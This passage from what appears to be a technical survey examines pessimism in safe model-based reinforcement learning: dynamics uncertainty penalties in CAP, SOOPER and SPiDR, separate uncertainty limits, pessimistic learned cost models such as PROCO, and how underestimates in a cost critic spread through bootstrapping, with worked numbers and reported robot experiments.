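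The agent also has to estimate $D$ from data. After 1,000 steps without a fall, a tipping chance of 0.003 is still plausible, which raises the total penalty to 29.7. The worst-case cost over the same range of tipping chances is 22.9. The total penalty is higher because the simulated robot never tips and so incurs a penalty on every step, whereas a real robot can fall only once.

The tabular formula is looser still. Take 64 states, 4 actions, 500 visits to each pair of state and action, and a failure probability $\delta$ of 5 percent. Then

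$$u=\sqrt{\frac{64}{8\times500}\ln\frac{4\times64\times4}{0.05}}\approx0.40$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is about 39 per step, although the highest possible step cost is 1. The total discounted penalty is about 3,900, although no policy can have a true cost above 100. Reducing that total to 5 would require roughly 310 million visits to each state-action pair.

Several parts of the derivation contribute to this. Using $V_{\max}$ treats all misplaced probability as a switch from a zero-cost future to the worst one. The true $\Delta$ also has a sign, so errors that make the simulator look too dangerous offset errors that make it look too safe, while the penalty increases with both. Finally, the counting formula allows the next state to be any of the 64. If these are cells of a grid and the agent knows that each move can end in at most four of them, replacing the 64 outside the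 logarithm with 4 lowers $u$ to about 0.10 and the penalty to about 10 per step, which is still ten times the highest possible cost.

### CAP's adjustable penalty

Ma and colleagues acknowledged that with the theoretical penalty the problem might have no solution at all. For their experiments they kept the shape of the formula and made its size adjustable, with $u=\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ in the tabular case. After each episode on the real task, the agent updated $\kappa$ by

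$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \kappa+\alpha\,(J_c-d)\big)$$

where $J_c$ is the cost it had just measured and $\alpha$ a learning rate. An episode over budget makes the agent more cautious, and an episode under budget makes it less so. The rule comes from control engineering, where the same kind of feedback keeps a room at a set temperature.

This gives up the guarantee, because $\kappa$ keeps falling as long as the agent stays under budget, and nothing in the rule stops the fall before a policy exceeds the budget. With a budget of zero, $\kappa$ can instead only rise or stay where it is, because measured cost is never negative.

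The first tests, in 2021, used 100 randomly generated gridworlds of 64 cells, in which a move went in a random direction 20 percent of the time. Each run had 30 rounds of 500 steps. None of CAP's policies violated the cost limit. With $\kappa$ fixed at 0.1, an average of 0.7 of the 30 policies in a run violated it, compared with 6.0 at 0.01 and 10.2 without a penalty. CAP earned almost as much reward as the version without a penalty (0.494 against 0.50), while the versions with a fixed $\kappa$ earned between 0.454 and 0.468.

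The experiment did not test the theorem's penalty, although Ma and colleagues took the result as confirmation of their theory. At a 5 percent failure probability, the theorem corresponds to a $\kappa$ of about 8.9, at least 89 times the fixed values they tried. By the end of a run, each state-action pair had been visited only 59 times on average, and at 59 visits the theoretical $u$ exceeds 1, the largest possible error in a probability. CAP's starting point may also explain part of its advantage. CAP set its initial $\kappa$ by halving 10 until the problem had a solution, so unlike the fixed versions, it started close to the strictest feasible penalty. The count of zero is also slightly puzzling, because CAP's average reward in the first round was above that of the best safe policy, and Ma and colleagues explained the high reward by saying that the first policy may break the constraint.

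For larger problems CAP used a planner that samples action sequences in the learned model, keeps the best of those whose penalized cost is within the limit, and samples again around them. For the running robot HalfCheetah, the cost was its speed, with a limit at half the speed of an unconstrained expert. In Car-Racing the agent saw the track from above as an image, and any step on which a wheel skidded cost 1, with a limit of zero. The table gives reward and cost at the end of training and the number of training episodes over the limit:

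| $\kappa$ | HalfCheetah reward | Cost (limit 152) | Episodes over, of 100 | Car-Racing reward | Cost (limit 0) | Episodes over, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |

The results depended heavily on the size of the penalty. On HalfCheetah, a $\kappa$ of 0.1 allowed violations in most episodes, while a $\kappa$ of 10 made the robot do slightly worse than random actions, which earned −29. The adaptive rule found a workable value without a manual search, but a fixed $\kappa$ of 1 was safer. It caused no violations on HalfCheetah and a third as many as the adaptive rule on Car-Racing, but it lost a quarter of the reward on HalfCheetah and most of it on Car-Racing. The adaptive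 rule targets the limit, so it ends up close to it.

CAP also needed far less experience than model-free algorithms. On HalfCheetah, the model-free algorithm PPO-Lagrangian took a million steps to reach about the same reward and cost as CAP reached in 100,000, and it went over the limit in 108 episodes during that training. Any model-based method would achieve much of that reduction in experience. The comparison with a $\kappa$ of 0 is better evidence for the penalty itself, since everything else stayed the same and violations fell from 80 without the penalty to fewer than 2 with it.

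CAP's penalty for HalfCheetah has a conceptual flaw, because it measures aleatoric uncertainty. The agent trained an ensemble of five networks, and $u$ was the width of the widest Gaussian that any of them predicted. Suppose all five have correctly learned that loose gravel scatters the robot by about 10 centimetres. Their predictions match, and the expected cost already includes the scatter, but the agent still incurs the full penalty for crossing gravel, however much data it collects. The flaw probably did little harm on HalfCheetah, because its simulated physics is deterministic and the predicted width mostly reflects what the networks have not yet fit. On a task with real noise, it could make the agent avoid places where its model is already accurate.

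The Car-Racing version avoids this problem. It measures uncertainty as the disagreement among five networks that predict the image model's next internal state. Ma and colleagues had to multiply this disagreement by at least 10,000 to make it comparable to the other penalty. Because the cost in Car-Racing is either 0 or 1, they also added the uncertainty to the score of the classifier that predicts skids rather than to the cost itself. The penalty can therefore only change a step from safe to unsafe, which adds at most 1 to its cost.

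### SOOPER's penalty and its safe fallback

A theoretical penalty may leave the agent without any acceptable policy. SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, avoids this by starting with a policy that is already safe, called the prior policy. This policy might come from a simulator or recorded data, and it can be slow and cautious. SOOPER applies the penalty to the cost of following the prior policy and uses the result to decide how long a more exploratory policy may choose the actions.

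The central quantity is the penalized cost of taking action $a$ now and following the prior policy $\hat\pi$ from then on:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

The states follow the best prediction $\mu$ plus the environment's noise, and $\sigma$ is the epistemic uncertainty of that prediction. A critic can learn $Q$ by ordinary bootstrapping, so the agent never has to search for the worst model. Wendl and colleagues prove that $Q$ is an upper bound on the cost under the worst plausible dynamics if the model is well calibrated and

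$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\beta}{\sigma_w}$$

The first factor is CAP's $\gamma V_{\max}$, where $\bar C$ is the larger of the highest possible step cost and a constant of the statistical model. The second factor converts a distance into a probability. $\beta$ is the multiplier from the error bounds, $d_x$ is the number of state dimensions and $\sigma_w$ is the size of the environment's noise. $\sigma_w$ is in the denominator for the same reason as in SBSRL's margin.

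The formula gives very large weights. With a maximum cost of 1 per step, a discount of 0.99, four state dimensions, $\beta=2$ and noise of 0.1, $\lambda$ is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.00001 on every step then adds 5.9 to the total cost, which alone exceeds a budget of 5.

During a real episode, the agent keeps a running total of the discounted cost it has paid. At step $t$ the new policy proposes an action, and the agent carries it out only if

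$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau)+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d$$

The agent switches to the prior policy for the rest of the episode if the cost so far plus the discounted $Q$ exceeds the budget. Suppose the budget is 5 and the agent has accumulated a cost of 2 after 50 steps, when the discount factor has dropped to 0.605. If $Q$ is 4, the sum is $2 + 0.605 \times 4 \approx 4.4$ and the new policy continues. If $Q$ is 6, the sum is about 5.6 and the prior policy takes over. The rule guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost is within the budget in every episode of training.

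An oversized penalty does less damage here than in CAP, because it makes the agent hand control to the prior policy too early but leaves it no worse off than if it had used that policy throughout. The new policy can also pass through states for which a check at the start of the episode would have been too pessimistic, since the running total reflects what actually happened. However, the method must be given a prior policy that is safe under every dynamics function that is plausible before learning starts, so much of the pessimism moves into choosing that policy.

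SOOPER trains the new policy in the learned simulator without a cost constraint. Whenever the check would fail, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from that point. The new policy therefore learns to avoid the handover where it can do better than the prior policy. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the agent's costs stayed high on two tasks because it had no reason to avoid triggering the handover.

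SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on all five simulated tasks, where the prior policy came from a simulator with slightly wrong physics. No competitor that also stayed within budget earned clearly more reward. On a small remote-controlled race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the prior policy over five runs and satisfied the constraint in each. It also stayed within budget when uniform noise of up to 0.25 disturbed actions that range from −1 to 1, although the proof assumes a different kind of noise.

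The working version estimates $\sigma$ from the disagreement among neural networks and treats $\lambda$ as a hyperparameter. Wendl and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on a cart-pole swing-up task and found that larger values made constraint satisfaction more consistent and reduced reward only slightly. This is direct evidence that the penalty contributes to safety, but it covers a single task, and the fallback limits how much reward a large penalty can remove. An agent that must satisfy the penalized constraint without a fallback would probably lose more reward, as CAP's results with a $\kappa$ of 10 suggest. In the experiments, the agent also learned the cost function and added a bound for the errors in it.

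### SPiDR and disagreement among simulators

The prior policies for SOOPER's simulated tasks came from *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which applies a similar penalty before the robot has any real experience. *SPiDR* addresses the case where an engineer has a physics simulator but does not know the real robot's exact friction, masses or motor strengths. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which trains the policy in many copies of the simulator with different values for these parameters. Constraining the average cost over the copies does not guarantee safety on the real robot, because its cost may be higher than the average.

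As and colleagues give an example in which this fails even though every simulator is nearly right. Each of two initial actions leads either to a state that costs 1 at every step forever or to a state that costs nothing. The more rewarding action leads to the costly state with probability 0.55 in every simulator and 0.60 in reality. At a discount of 0.99, the predicted cost of taking that action is 54.5 and the true cost is 59.4. With a budget of 54.5, a policy that takes it looks acceptable but is unsafe.

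SPiDR bounds the real cost using the simulation lemma with a different measure of error. Let $W(s,a)$ be the Wasserstein distance between the true and simulated next-state distributions, roughly the average distance the simulated states would have to move to match the real ones. Let $L$ be the most that $V_c$ can change per unit of distance. Then $\Delta\le L\,W$, and a penalty of $\gamma L\,W(s,a)$ per step is enough to guarantee safety. SPiDR's penalized cost also multiplies this penalty by $1/(1-\gamma)$, a factor of 100 at a discount of 0.99, which the lemma does not require. The guarantee still holds with the extra factor, which makes no difference in practice because the penalty's weight is tunable.

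Measuring error as a distance penalises a one-centimetre error in the robot's position a hundredth as much as a one-metre error, whereas CAP's total variation, the share of misplaced probability, can treat both predictions as completely wrong. This advantage disappears near a sharp edge. If a centimetre separates level floor from a staircase, $L$ has to be large enough for that spot, and the same $L$ then applies to errors in the middle of an empty room.

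The engineer cannot compute $W$ without real data, so SPiDR estimates it from disagreement. At each simulated step it passes the same state and action to $n$ simulators with different parameters, which return next states $s_1,\dots,s_n$, and it adds up the variance of each component:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_{j}\operatorname{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j})$$

For a four-legged robot, this quantity rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped, because small differences in friction or strength then lead to very different outcomes. In a deterministic simulator, all of the variance comes from the differing parameters, so it reflects epistemic uncertainty. If the simulator is random, the variance also includes that randomness, and SPiDR has the same flaw as CAP's penalty for HalfCheetah.

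As and colleagues prove that a multiple of the variance, plus correction terms, bounds the true error with high probability. One of these terms represents the basic mismatch between the simulators and reality and does not shrink as $n$ grows. The proof also assumes that the next states are spread out by some minimum amount at every state and action. It needs this assumption because the simulators can all make the same wrong prediction, which gives zero variance despite the error. As and colleagues regard the assumption as mild because real systems are noisy, but noise in the environment is poor evidence about what the simulators leave out. In their two-action example, all the simulators are identical, so any penalty comes only from the randomness of the outcome.

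The experiments are more encouraging than this suggests. As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then ran them on a remote-controlled race car in five trials and on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot in ten. On both robots, plain domain randomization satisfied the constraint in simulation but violated it by a wide margin in reality, while SPiDR satisfied it in both settings. SPiDR also earned more reward on the car, because its slower driving kept it from overshooting the target. RAMU, another robust method, followed commands in only 12 percent of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, although As and colleagues used its default settings.

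In six simulated tasks with altered physics, SPiDR satisfied every constraint. For the race-car task, the training simulator left out the interaction between tyres and ground, so no choice of its parameters could reproduce the test conditions, but SPiDR was still the only method that satisfied the constraint. Fast manoeuvres are probably sensitive to almost any change in the physics, so a penalty on disagreement about known parameters also discourages behaviour that depends on unknown ones. In other tasks, behaviour that depends on unknown parameters may not be sensitive to the known ones, and the penalty would then not discourage it.

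SPiDR adds little training time when its simulators run in parallel on a graphics card. With eight or more simulators per step, it stayed within the safety budget on all three tasks used for this test, and training with up to 32 took only slightly longer than plain domain randomization. With images as input, a training run took 33 minutes instead of 30.

### When uncertainty and danger do not coincide

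All of these penalties weight uncertainty equally everywhere, although the simulation lemma weights each error by its effect on future cost. If a robot's dynamics model has high uncertainty about movement across an empty floor and low uncertainty about movement past a glass door, a penalty can push the robot towards the door.

*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) reports that penalizing dynamics uncertainty raised the collision rate from 26 to 34 percent in a collision-avoidance task. The correlation between model uncertainty and actual risk was below 0.15. Planning also worked equally well with four simulators whose prediction errors differed by up to a factor of two, which is further evidence that more accurate predictions do not necessarily make planning safer. Signals tied directly to collisions, such as the smallest distance measured by a laser scanner or the estimated time to impact,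 lowered the collision rate to between 1 and 14 percent without any change to the simulator or planner.

This is consistent with the theorems, because a penalty large enough to cover the true error still bounds the true cost. But planners use far smaller weights in practice, and a small penalty in the wrong places only distorts the choice of route. Success with CAP or SPiDR may therefore depend on the hard-to-predict movements also being the dangerous ones, as they tend to be in locomotion tasks. A designer has less reason to expect this in navigation among obstacles.

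### Limiting uncertainty separately from cost

*Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MUARL, a method that sets separate limits on cost and model uncertainty instead of converting uncertainty into cost. Its planner samples many action sequences and raises one weight while predicted cost exceeds its limit and a second weight while model uncertainty exceeds its limit. The dynamics model is a single network rather than an ensemble. It outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions, which gives separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in one pass.

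Separate limits keep the predicted cost readable, since a designer can see whether a plan fails because it looks dangerous or because the model is unsure. They do not remove the question of how much uncertainty is worth how much cost. Suppose a policy has a predicted cost of at most $d_1$ and a total uncertainty of at most $d_2$, where the uncertainty is a valid bound on the prediction error $D$. The derivation of CAP's bound then gives

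$$J_c(\pi)\le d_1+\gamma V_{\max}\,d_2$$

To guarantee a budget of 5, the designer could limit predicted cost to 4 and the uncertainty penalty to 1. A policy with a predicted cost of 0 and a penalty of 3 would satisfy a single constraint on the sum, which is below 5, but would exceed the separate limit on the penalty. Separate limits are stricter for the same guarantee. They can be looser if they don't have to sum to at most 5, but then they no longer guarantee that the true cost stays within the budget.

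In a navigation task with a simulated car, MUARL was much better than an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar situations. On the navigation tasks of Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, its variants satisfied the constraints more often and had lower total costs than model-free and other model-based methods, with competitive reward. The better uncertainty estimates and the separate limit may each explain part of this improvement.

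*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) goes further and treats uncertain regions as forbidden. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, measures how much of the spread in a predicted next state is due to epistemic uncertainty, and counts a state and action as sufficiently certain if this is below a threshold. It then trains a safety filter entirely inside the learned dynamics model. The filter receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the system is safe and in the certain region. Failing and leaving that region both end the simulated episode with the same penalty of $-1/(1-\gamma)$.

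On the real system, a separate control policy proposes each action. The filter splits the possible actions with a straight boundary, and if the proposal lies on the forbidden side, the agent takes the nearest allowed action. Training also rewards the filter for forbidding as little as possible. The new data make the dynamics model reliable in more places, so the certain region grows and the next filter can be more permissive. The method needs a definition of failure and some initial data, but no safe prior policy.

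Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that must carry a balanced pole to a goal near its physical limits, and on Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state dimensions. Over ten runs per task, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than any of the three methods they compared it with. On the cart task, it had at most one failure per run and earned the highest reward among the safe methods. On Walker, it earned about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian. A model-based method without safety mechanisms earned more reward on both tasks.

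The gap in failures partly reflects different aims. PPO-Lagrangian keeps an average cost within a limit and accepts some failures, while Dyna-SAuR tries to avoid every one. A strict threshold suits that aim, but it applies regardless of what lies in the uncertain region. The agent avoids unfamiliar open floor as strictly as an unfamiliar ledge, and no reward can justify crossing either, whereas a penalized agent may cross if it has enough budget left. On the cart task, the certain region grew until it included the goal. On Walker, it grew much less and the reward stopped improving, which Eisele and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of expanding the region in a high-dimensional space.

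## Making the learned cost function pessimistic

Dynamics penalties account for errors in predicting the robot's state, but not for errors in the cost assigned to a correctly predicted state. If the designer writes the cost as a formula over the state, such as a cost of 1 whenever the robot's speed exceeds 2 metres per second, the cost model is exact and a safety margin on it only reduces reward. The analysis of CAP and the main safety proof for SOOPER both assume a known cost of this kind.

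The agent has to learn the cost function when nobody can write a formula for it, or when the formula needs information the agent lacks. A robot with a bump sensor can record a cost of 1 at each collision, but to plan ahead it must predict from camera images which actions will set off the sensor. In other projects, a person labels recorded steps as acceptable or not. Either way, the agent fits a cost model to a limited set of examples, and the model may be wrong about situations unlike those examples.

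Cost-model pessimism replaces the predicted cost of a step with an upper bound:

$$\bar c(s,a)=\hat c(s,a)+b(s,a)\ \ge\ c(s,a)$$

If this holds at every state and action the simulator visits, the cost-model term of the error split cannot be positive, so errors in the cost model cannot make a policy look safer than it is. The margin $b$ only has to cover the error on the current step. A constant margin adds $b/(1-\gamma)$ to the total cost, or $100b$ at a discount of 0.99.

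### Upper bounds from data

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the agent can set $b$ by counting visits. Suppose step costs lie between 0 and 1 and may vary at random from visit to visit, and $\hat c$ is the average over $n(s,a)$ visits. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, then gives

$$b(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{|S||A|}{\delta}}$$

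With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound holds for all states and actions simultaneously. With 64 states, 4 actions, 500 visits to each state-action pair and $\delta = 0.05$, $b$ is about 0.09. This adds 9.2 to the total cost, which exceeds a budget of 5. About 1,700 visits per pair reduce the addition to 5, whereas the theoretical dynamics penalty in CAP needed 310 million visits for the same result. An agent that learns both the dynamics and the cost function has to add both margins.

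Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for the noisiest possible cost, so its margin is often larger than necessary for yes-or-no costs. If an action causes a collision with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ visits is $(1-p)^n$. After 500 visits without a collision, $p$ is therefore at most 0.017 at the same confidence level, which adds only 1.7 to the total. If the cost of a state and action never varies, one visit is enough to learn it, and the margin there can be zero.

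Counting visits fails in continuous environments, because a robot never returns to exactly the same position. A Gaussian process can use nearby measurements instead. Its upper bound is the predicted cost plus a margin of $\beta$ times the standard deviation, which grows with distance from the data. For example, if a typical Gaussian process has a standard deviation of 1 before any data and a smoothness scale of 50 centimetres, one exact measurement reduces the standard deviation to 0.10 at a distance of 5 centimetres, 0.80 at 50 centimetres and 0.99 at a metre. With $\beta=2$, the margin at 50 centimetres is 1.6. If no step can cost more than 1, the agent can cap the bound at 1, and it then in effect treats unfamiliar places as collisions.

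The guarantee for a Gaussian process requires a smooth cost, but collision costs usually jump. In the race-car task used by Wendl and colleagues, the cost is zero just outside an obstacle and equals the car's kinetic energy just inside it, although their theory assumes a smooth cost. Near such an edge, a smooth model can predict the wrong cost with low uncertainty. A designer can avoid the problem by modelling a smooth quantity instead, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The agent then computes a lower bound on that distance and assigns a cost of 1 wherever the bound is below the safe limit.

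With image observations, the usual choice is an ensemble of cost predictors. The upper bound is their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation, or the highest prediction. This works directly for a continuous cost such as kinetic energy. However, there is no proof that the bound is calibrated, and if the training data contains no collisions, the predictors may all output zero, which makes the upper bound zero as well.

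### SOOPER with an unknown cost

In an appendix, Wendl and colleagues extend SOOPER's safety guarantee to a cost that the agent has to learn. The agent trains a cost model with a best prediction $\mu_c$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_c$. They assume that the cost meets the same kind of smoothness condition as the dynamics and that the cost model is well calibrated, so that $|c-\mu_c|\le\beta\sigma_c$ at every state and action with high probability. The penalized cost of taking action $a$ and then following the prior policy $\hat\pi$ becomes

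$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\underbrace{\mu_c+\beta\sigma_c}_{\text{cost bound}}+\underbrace{\lambda\,\|\sigma\|}_{\text{dynamics penalty}}\big)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

with every term evaluated at $(s_t,a_t)$.

The proof needs only one new step. In the original proof, the true step costs plus the dynamics penalties, summed along rollouts of the best-guess dynamics model, are at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible dynamics. The agent no longer knows the true step costs, but calibration ensures that each is at most $\mu_c+\beta\sigma_c$ at the same state and action, so substituting this bound cannot lower the sum. $Q$ is therefore still an upper bound, and SOOPER still hands control to the prior policy early enough.

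The substitution does not change the simulated states, because the prior policy and the dynamics model stay the same. An error in the cost model therefore affects only the step where it occurs, and $\sigma_c$ needs no weight beyond $\beta$.

SOOPER's safety check also uses the cost that the agent has accumulated so far in the current episode. This total needs no upper bound if the agent measures the cost of each real step, as it can with a bump sensor. If a person labels the steps after the episode, the agent cannot compute the total in time and would have to use an upper bound for it too.

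Wendl and colleagues did not test a version of SOOPER without the cost bound, so their results do not show how much the bound contributed.

### Why the dynamics penalty is so much larger

Take the values that gave SOOPER a theoretical $\lambda$ of 5,940, among them a discount of 0.99, noise of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 2. If the uncertainty is 0.001 in both models, the dynamics penalty is about 5.9 per step, while the cost-model term is $2\times0.001=0.002$. The ratio between them is

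$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\underbrace{\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}_{99}\times\underbrace{\frac{1+\sqrt{d_x}}{\sigma_w}}_{30}=2{,}970$$

The factor of 99 comes from the horizon and the factor of 30 mainly from the noise scale. The cost-model term needs neither, because a wrong cost affects only one step and is already in units of cost. Both factors depend heavily on the task:

| Discount | Noise | Dynamics penalty per step | Cost-model term per step |
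|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 5.94 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.594 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.054 | 0.002 |

This comparison of two worst-case margins gives little indication of which model will cause more harm, and an uncertainty of 0.001 means different things in the two models. It might be a millimetre in the dynamics model, but in the cost model it is a thousandth of the highest possible cost. A collision predictor that works from images may well have an uncertainty of 0.1, which makes the cost-model term 0.2 per step, or 20 in total, four times a budget of 5. The cost model's average uncertainty has to stay below 0.025 to keep the total addition below 5. Designers also use a smaller $\lambda$ in practice, which narrows the gap between the margins.

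Wendl and colleagues also give a simpler version with a single weight to tune. It treats the cost as one more predicted dimension and applies the weight $\lambda+\beta$ to the combined uncertainty. The bound is still valid if both predictions share the same statistical model, but it is far looser when the cost is harder to predict than the dynamics, because the large dynamics weight also applies to errors in the cost. With an uncertainty of 0.001 in both models, the total penalty rises from 5.9 to 8.4 per step. With a cost uncertainty of 0.1, it rises from about 6 to 594.

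### Predicting a collision for a whole plan

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) made early use of pessimism about a learned cost in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*. They wanted a robot to learn about obstacles from gentle collisions before it risked moving fast. They assumed the robot's dynamics were roughly known and the obstacles' locations were unknown.

Their predictor takes the current camera image and the next few planned actions, and outputs a single probability that a collision occurs at any point in the sequence, instead of scoring each step separately. For training, the robot cuts its recorded experience into short sequences and labels each by whether a collision occurred. Because the network predicts collisions directly from the image and planned actions, it needs no simulated states, and its errors include mistakes about where the actions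 lead.

A bound on the whole sequence can be tighter than a sum of step bounds. If each of six steps has an upper bound of 3 percent, the sum is 18 percent, although the predictor is unlikely to be that far off on all six at once. But a whole-sequence prediction covers only one fixed length and does not show which step is dangerous, so it does not fit easily into a CMDP, where the agent adds up discounted step costs and a critic's estimate of later costs.

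The uncertainty comes from an ensemble, with some units of each network switched off at random to create further variants. Each variant outputs a score $f$, which can be any number, and the function $L(f)=1/(1+e^{-f})$ turns it into a probability. Kahn and colleagues added the uncertainty to the score before this conversion:

$$\tilde P=L\big(\operatorname{mean}(f)+\lambda_{\text{std}}\operatorname{std}(f)\big)$$

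The order matters because $L$ is almost flat for very negative scores, so predictors' scores can differ widely while their probabilities all stay near zero. Suppose five networks output scores of −10, −8, −6, −4 and −2, which correspond to probabilities from 0.005 percent to 12 percent. Adding two standard deviations to the average probability gives 12 percent, while adding them to the average score gives 41 percent. CAP's skid penalty does the same with uncertainty about the dynamics.

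The planner multiplied $\tilde P$ by the square of the robot's speed and added the result to the cost of missing its target speed. Slowing down was therefore the lowest-cost response to uncertainty. The added term is a penalty in the objective and does not set a budget for collisions.

On a simulated quadrotor flying towards a pillar, the method reduced the speed of collisions during training. To check whether the robot was simply more cautious everywhere, Kahn and colleagues replaced the uncertainty with a constant. Values of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and reduced task performance. A value of 100 made training safer but task performance much worse. Raising the weight on collisions did not help either. This is good evidence that the benefit came from estimating where the predictor was unreliable.

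The evidence from real robots is weaker. A quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions over five runs, but it performed worse than the version without pessimism. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the planner got stuck in a poor solution or that the uncertainty estimates were too high. A remote-controlled car had 13 percent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and drove about as fast, but over only two runs.

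### A cost function for data without accidents

Kahn's robot could learn from its own collisions, but an agent that must learn from a fixed dataset may have almost no examples of accidents, because whoever collected the data took care to avoid them. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with PROCO, a method that replaces the missing examples with a written description of what is unsafe.

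A large language model receives the description and an explanation of the robot's sensor readings, and writes a short program that labels each state as safe or unsafe. It is instructed to count states close to a violation as unsafe. PROCO requires the program to flag all of the recorded unsafe transitions it is tested on (up to 100) and between 10 and 30 percent of the safe data. If the program fails either check, the language model gets feedback and tries again, up to ten times.

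In one task, a robot had to stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The first program used limits of 0.3 metres for hazards and 0.45 metres for pillars, and flagged only 2 percent of the safe data. After feedback, the program used limits of 0.6 and 0.75 metres and flagged 40 percent of it. The final version used 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

Even a rule that looks exact may need a margin. A simulated walking robot had a speed limit of 2.34, but its sensors recorded speed only at the end of each step, when the robot might already have slowed down. A program with a 5 percent margin caught 98 of the 100 unsafe examples and one with a 10 percent margin caught 99, so the language model widened the margin to 15 percent.

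Unlike a statistical upper bound, this margin does not shrink with more data and has no confidence level. The check on unsafe examples is also fairly weak. Even if the program was fixed in advance, catching 100 out of 100 representative examples only shows, at 95 percent confidence, that it misses no more than about 3 percent of violations. Revising the program on the same examples weakens the evidence further.

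PROCO then uses five learned dynamics models to create the unsafe examples that the data lack. It starts from recorded states, adds noise to the policy's actions and simulates one step. Each model predicts the next state, and PROCO labels the step unsafe if any prediction falls in the unsafe region. The label thus combines a wide cost function with pessimism about the dynamics. PROCO uses the simulated violations to train a value function that identifies states from which a violation is unavoidable, such as a car moving too fast to stop before a wall. A wide unsafe region helps because the simulator reaches it in fewer steps, so prediction errors have less time to build up.

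Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing algorithms and tested them on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, after removing all unsafe data from the training sets. The goal was to avoid every violation, although the evaluation counted a policy as safe if its normalized cost was at most 1. The table gives averages over all tasks:

| Algorithm | Cost alone | Cost with PROCO | Reward alone | Reward with PROCO | Safe tasks alone | Safe tasks with PROCO |
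|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0 | 15 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 1 | 12 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 2 | 8 |

The drop in cost is large, but reward also falls by between half and nearly three quarters. Some of the lost reward was available only by breaking the constraint. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of pessimism, because PROCO gives the agent a description of the danger that the original algorithms do not receive.

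Xue and colleagues provide a better test by removing the instruction to be conservative from FISOR with PROCO. This raised the average cost from 0.60 to 1.51 and reduced the number of safe tasks from 15 to 10, while reward rose only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.17. So most of the improvement over plain FISOR came from simply having a cost function and simulated violations, and the wide margin helped further on the harder tasks. The margin was unnecessary on HalfCheetah, where both versions had zero cost but the reward was 0.81 without the instruction and 0.48 with it.

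PROCO's margins suit a rule that forbids every violation, but they would be far too wide for most budgets on expected cost. If a policy spends 20 percent of its steps in states that are safe but flagged, and each flagged step costs 1, the false alarms alone add about 20 to the expected discounted cost, with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent with a budget of 5 would have to reject this policy even if it never caused an accident.

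## Making the cost critic pessimistic

With 15-step rollouts, much of the predicted cost comes from the cost critic, so an agent can accept an unsafe policy even if its dynamics model and cost model have large safety margins. Critic pessimism guards against this by replacing the critic's estimate with an upper bound or a deliberately raised value. Researchers developed most of these methods for model-free agents, whose critics learn from real experience, and the same formulas measure something different when the critic learns from simulated experience.

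### How an underestimate spreads

Most of these critics take an action as well as a state as input. For a recorded step with cost $c$ and next state $s'$, the critic's training target is

$$y=c+\gamma\,\hat Q_c\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

The policy favours actions whose cost $\hat Q_c$ underestimates, which lowers the targets. If five actions all have a true future cost of 4 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the lowest estimate averages 2.8. The targets would be right on average if the errors averaged zero and the policy's choices were independent of them.

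Bootstrapping passes this error on to earlier states. If selection lowers the estimated cost of the next state by $m$ at every step, the critic's total underestimate $B$ satisfies

$$B=\gamma(B+m),\qquad B=\frac{\gamma m}{1-\gamma}$$

At a discount of 0.99, an $m$ of 0.05 produces an underestimate of 4.95, almost all of a budget of 5. Real errors are less uniform, but a small bias at each step can still add up to a large underestimate.

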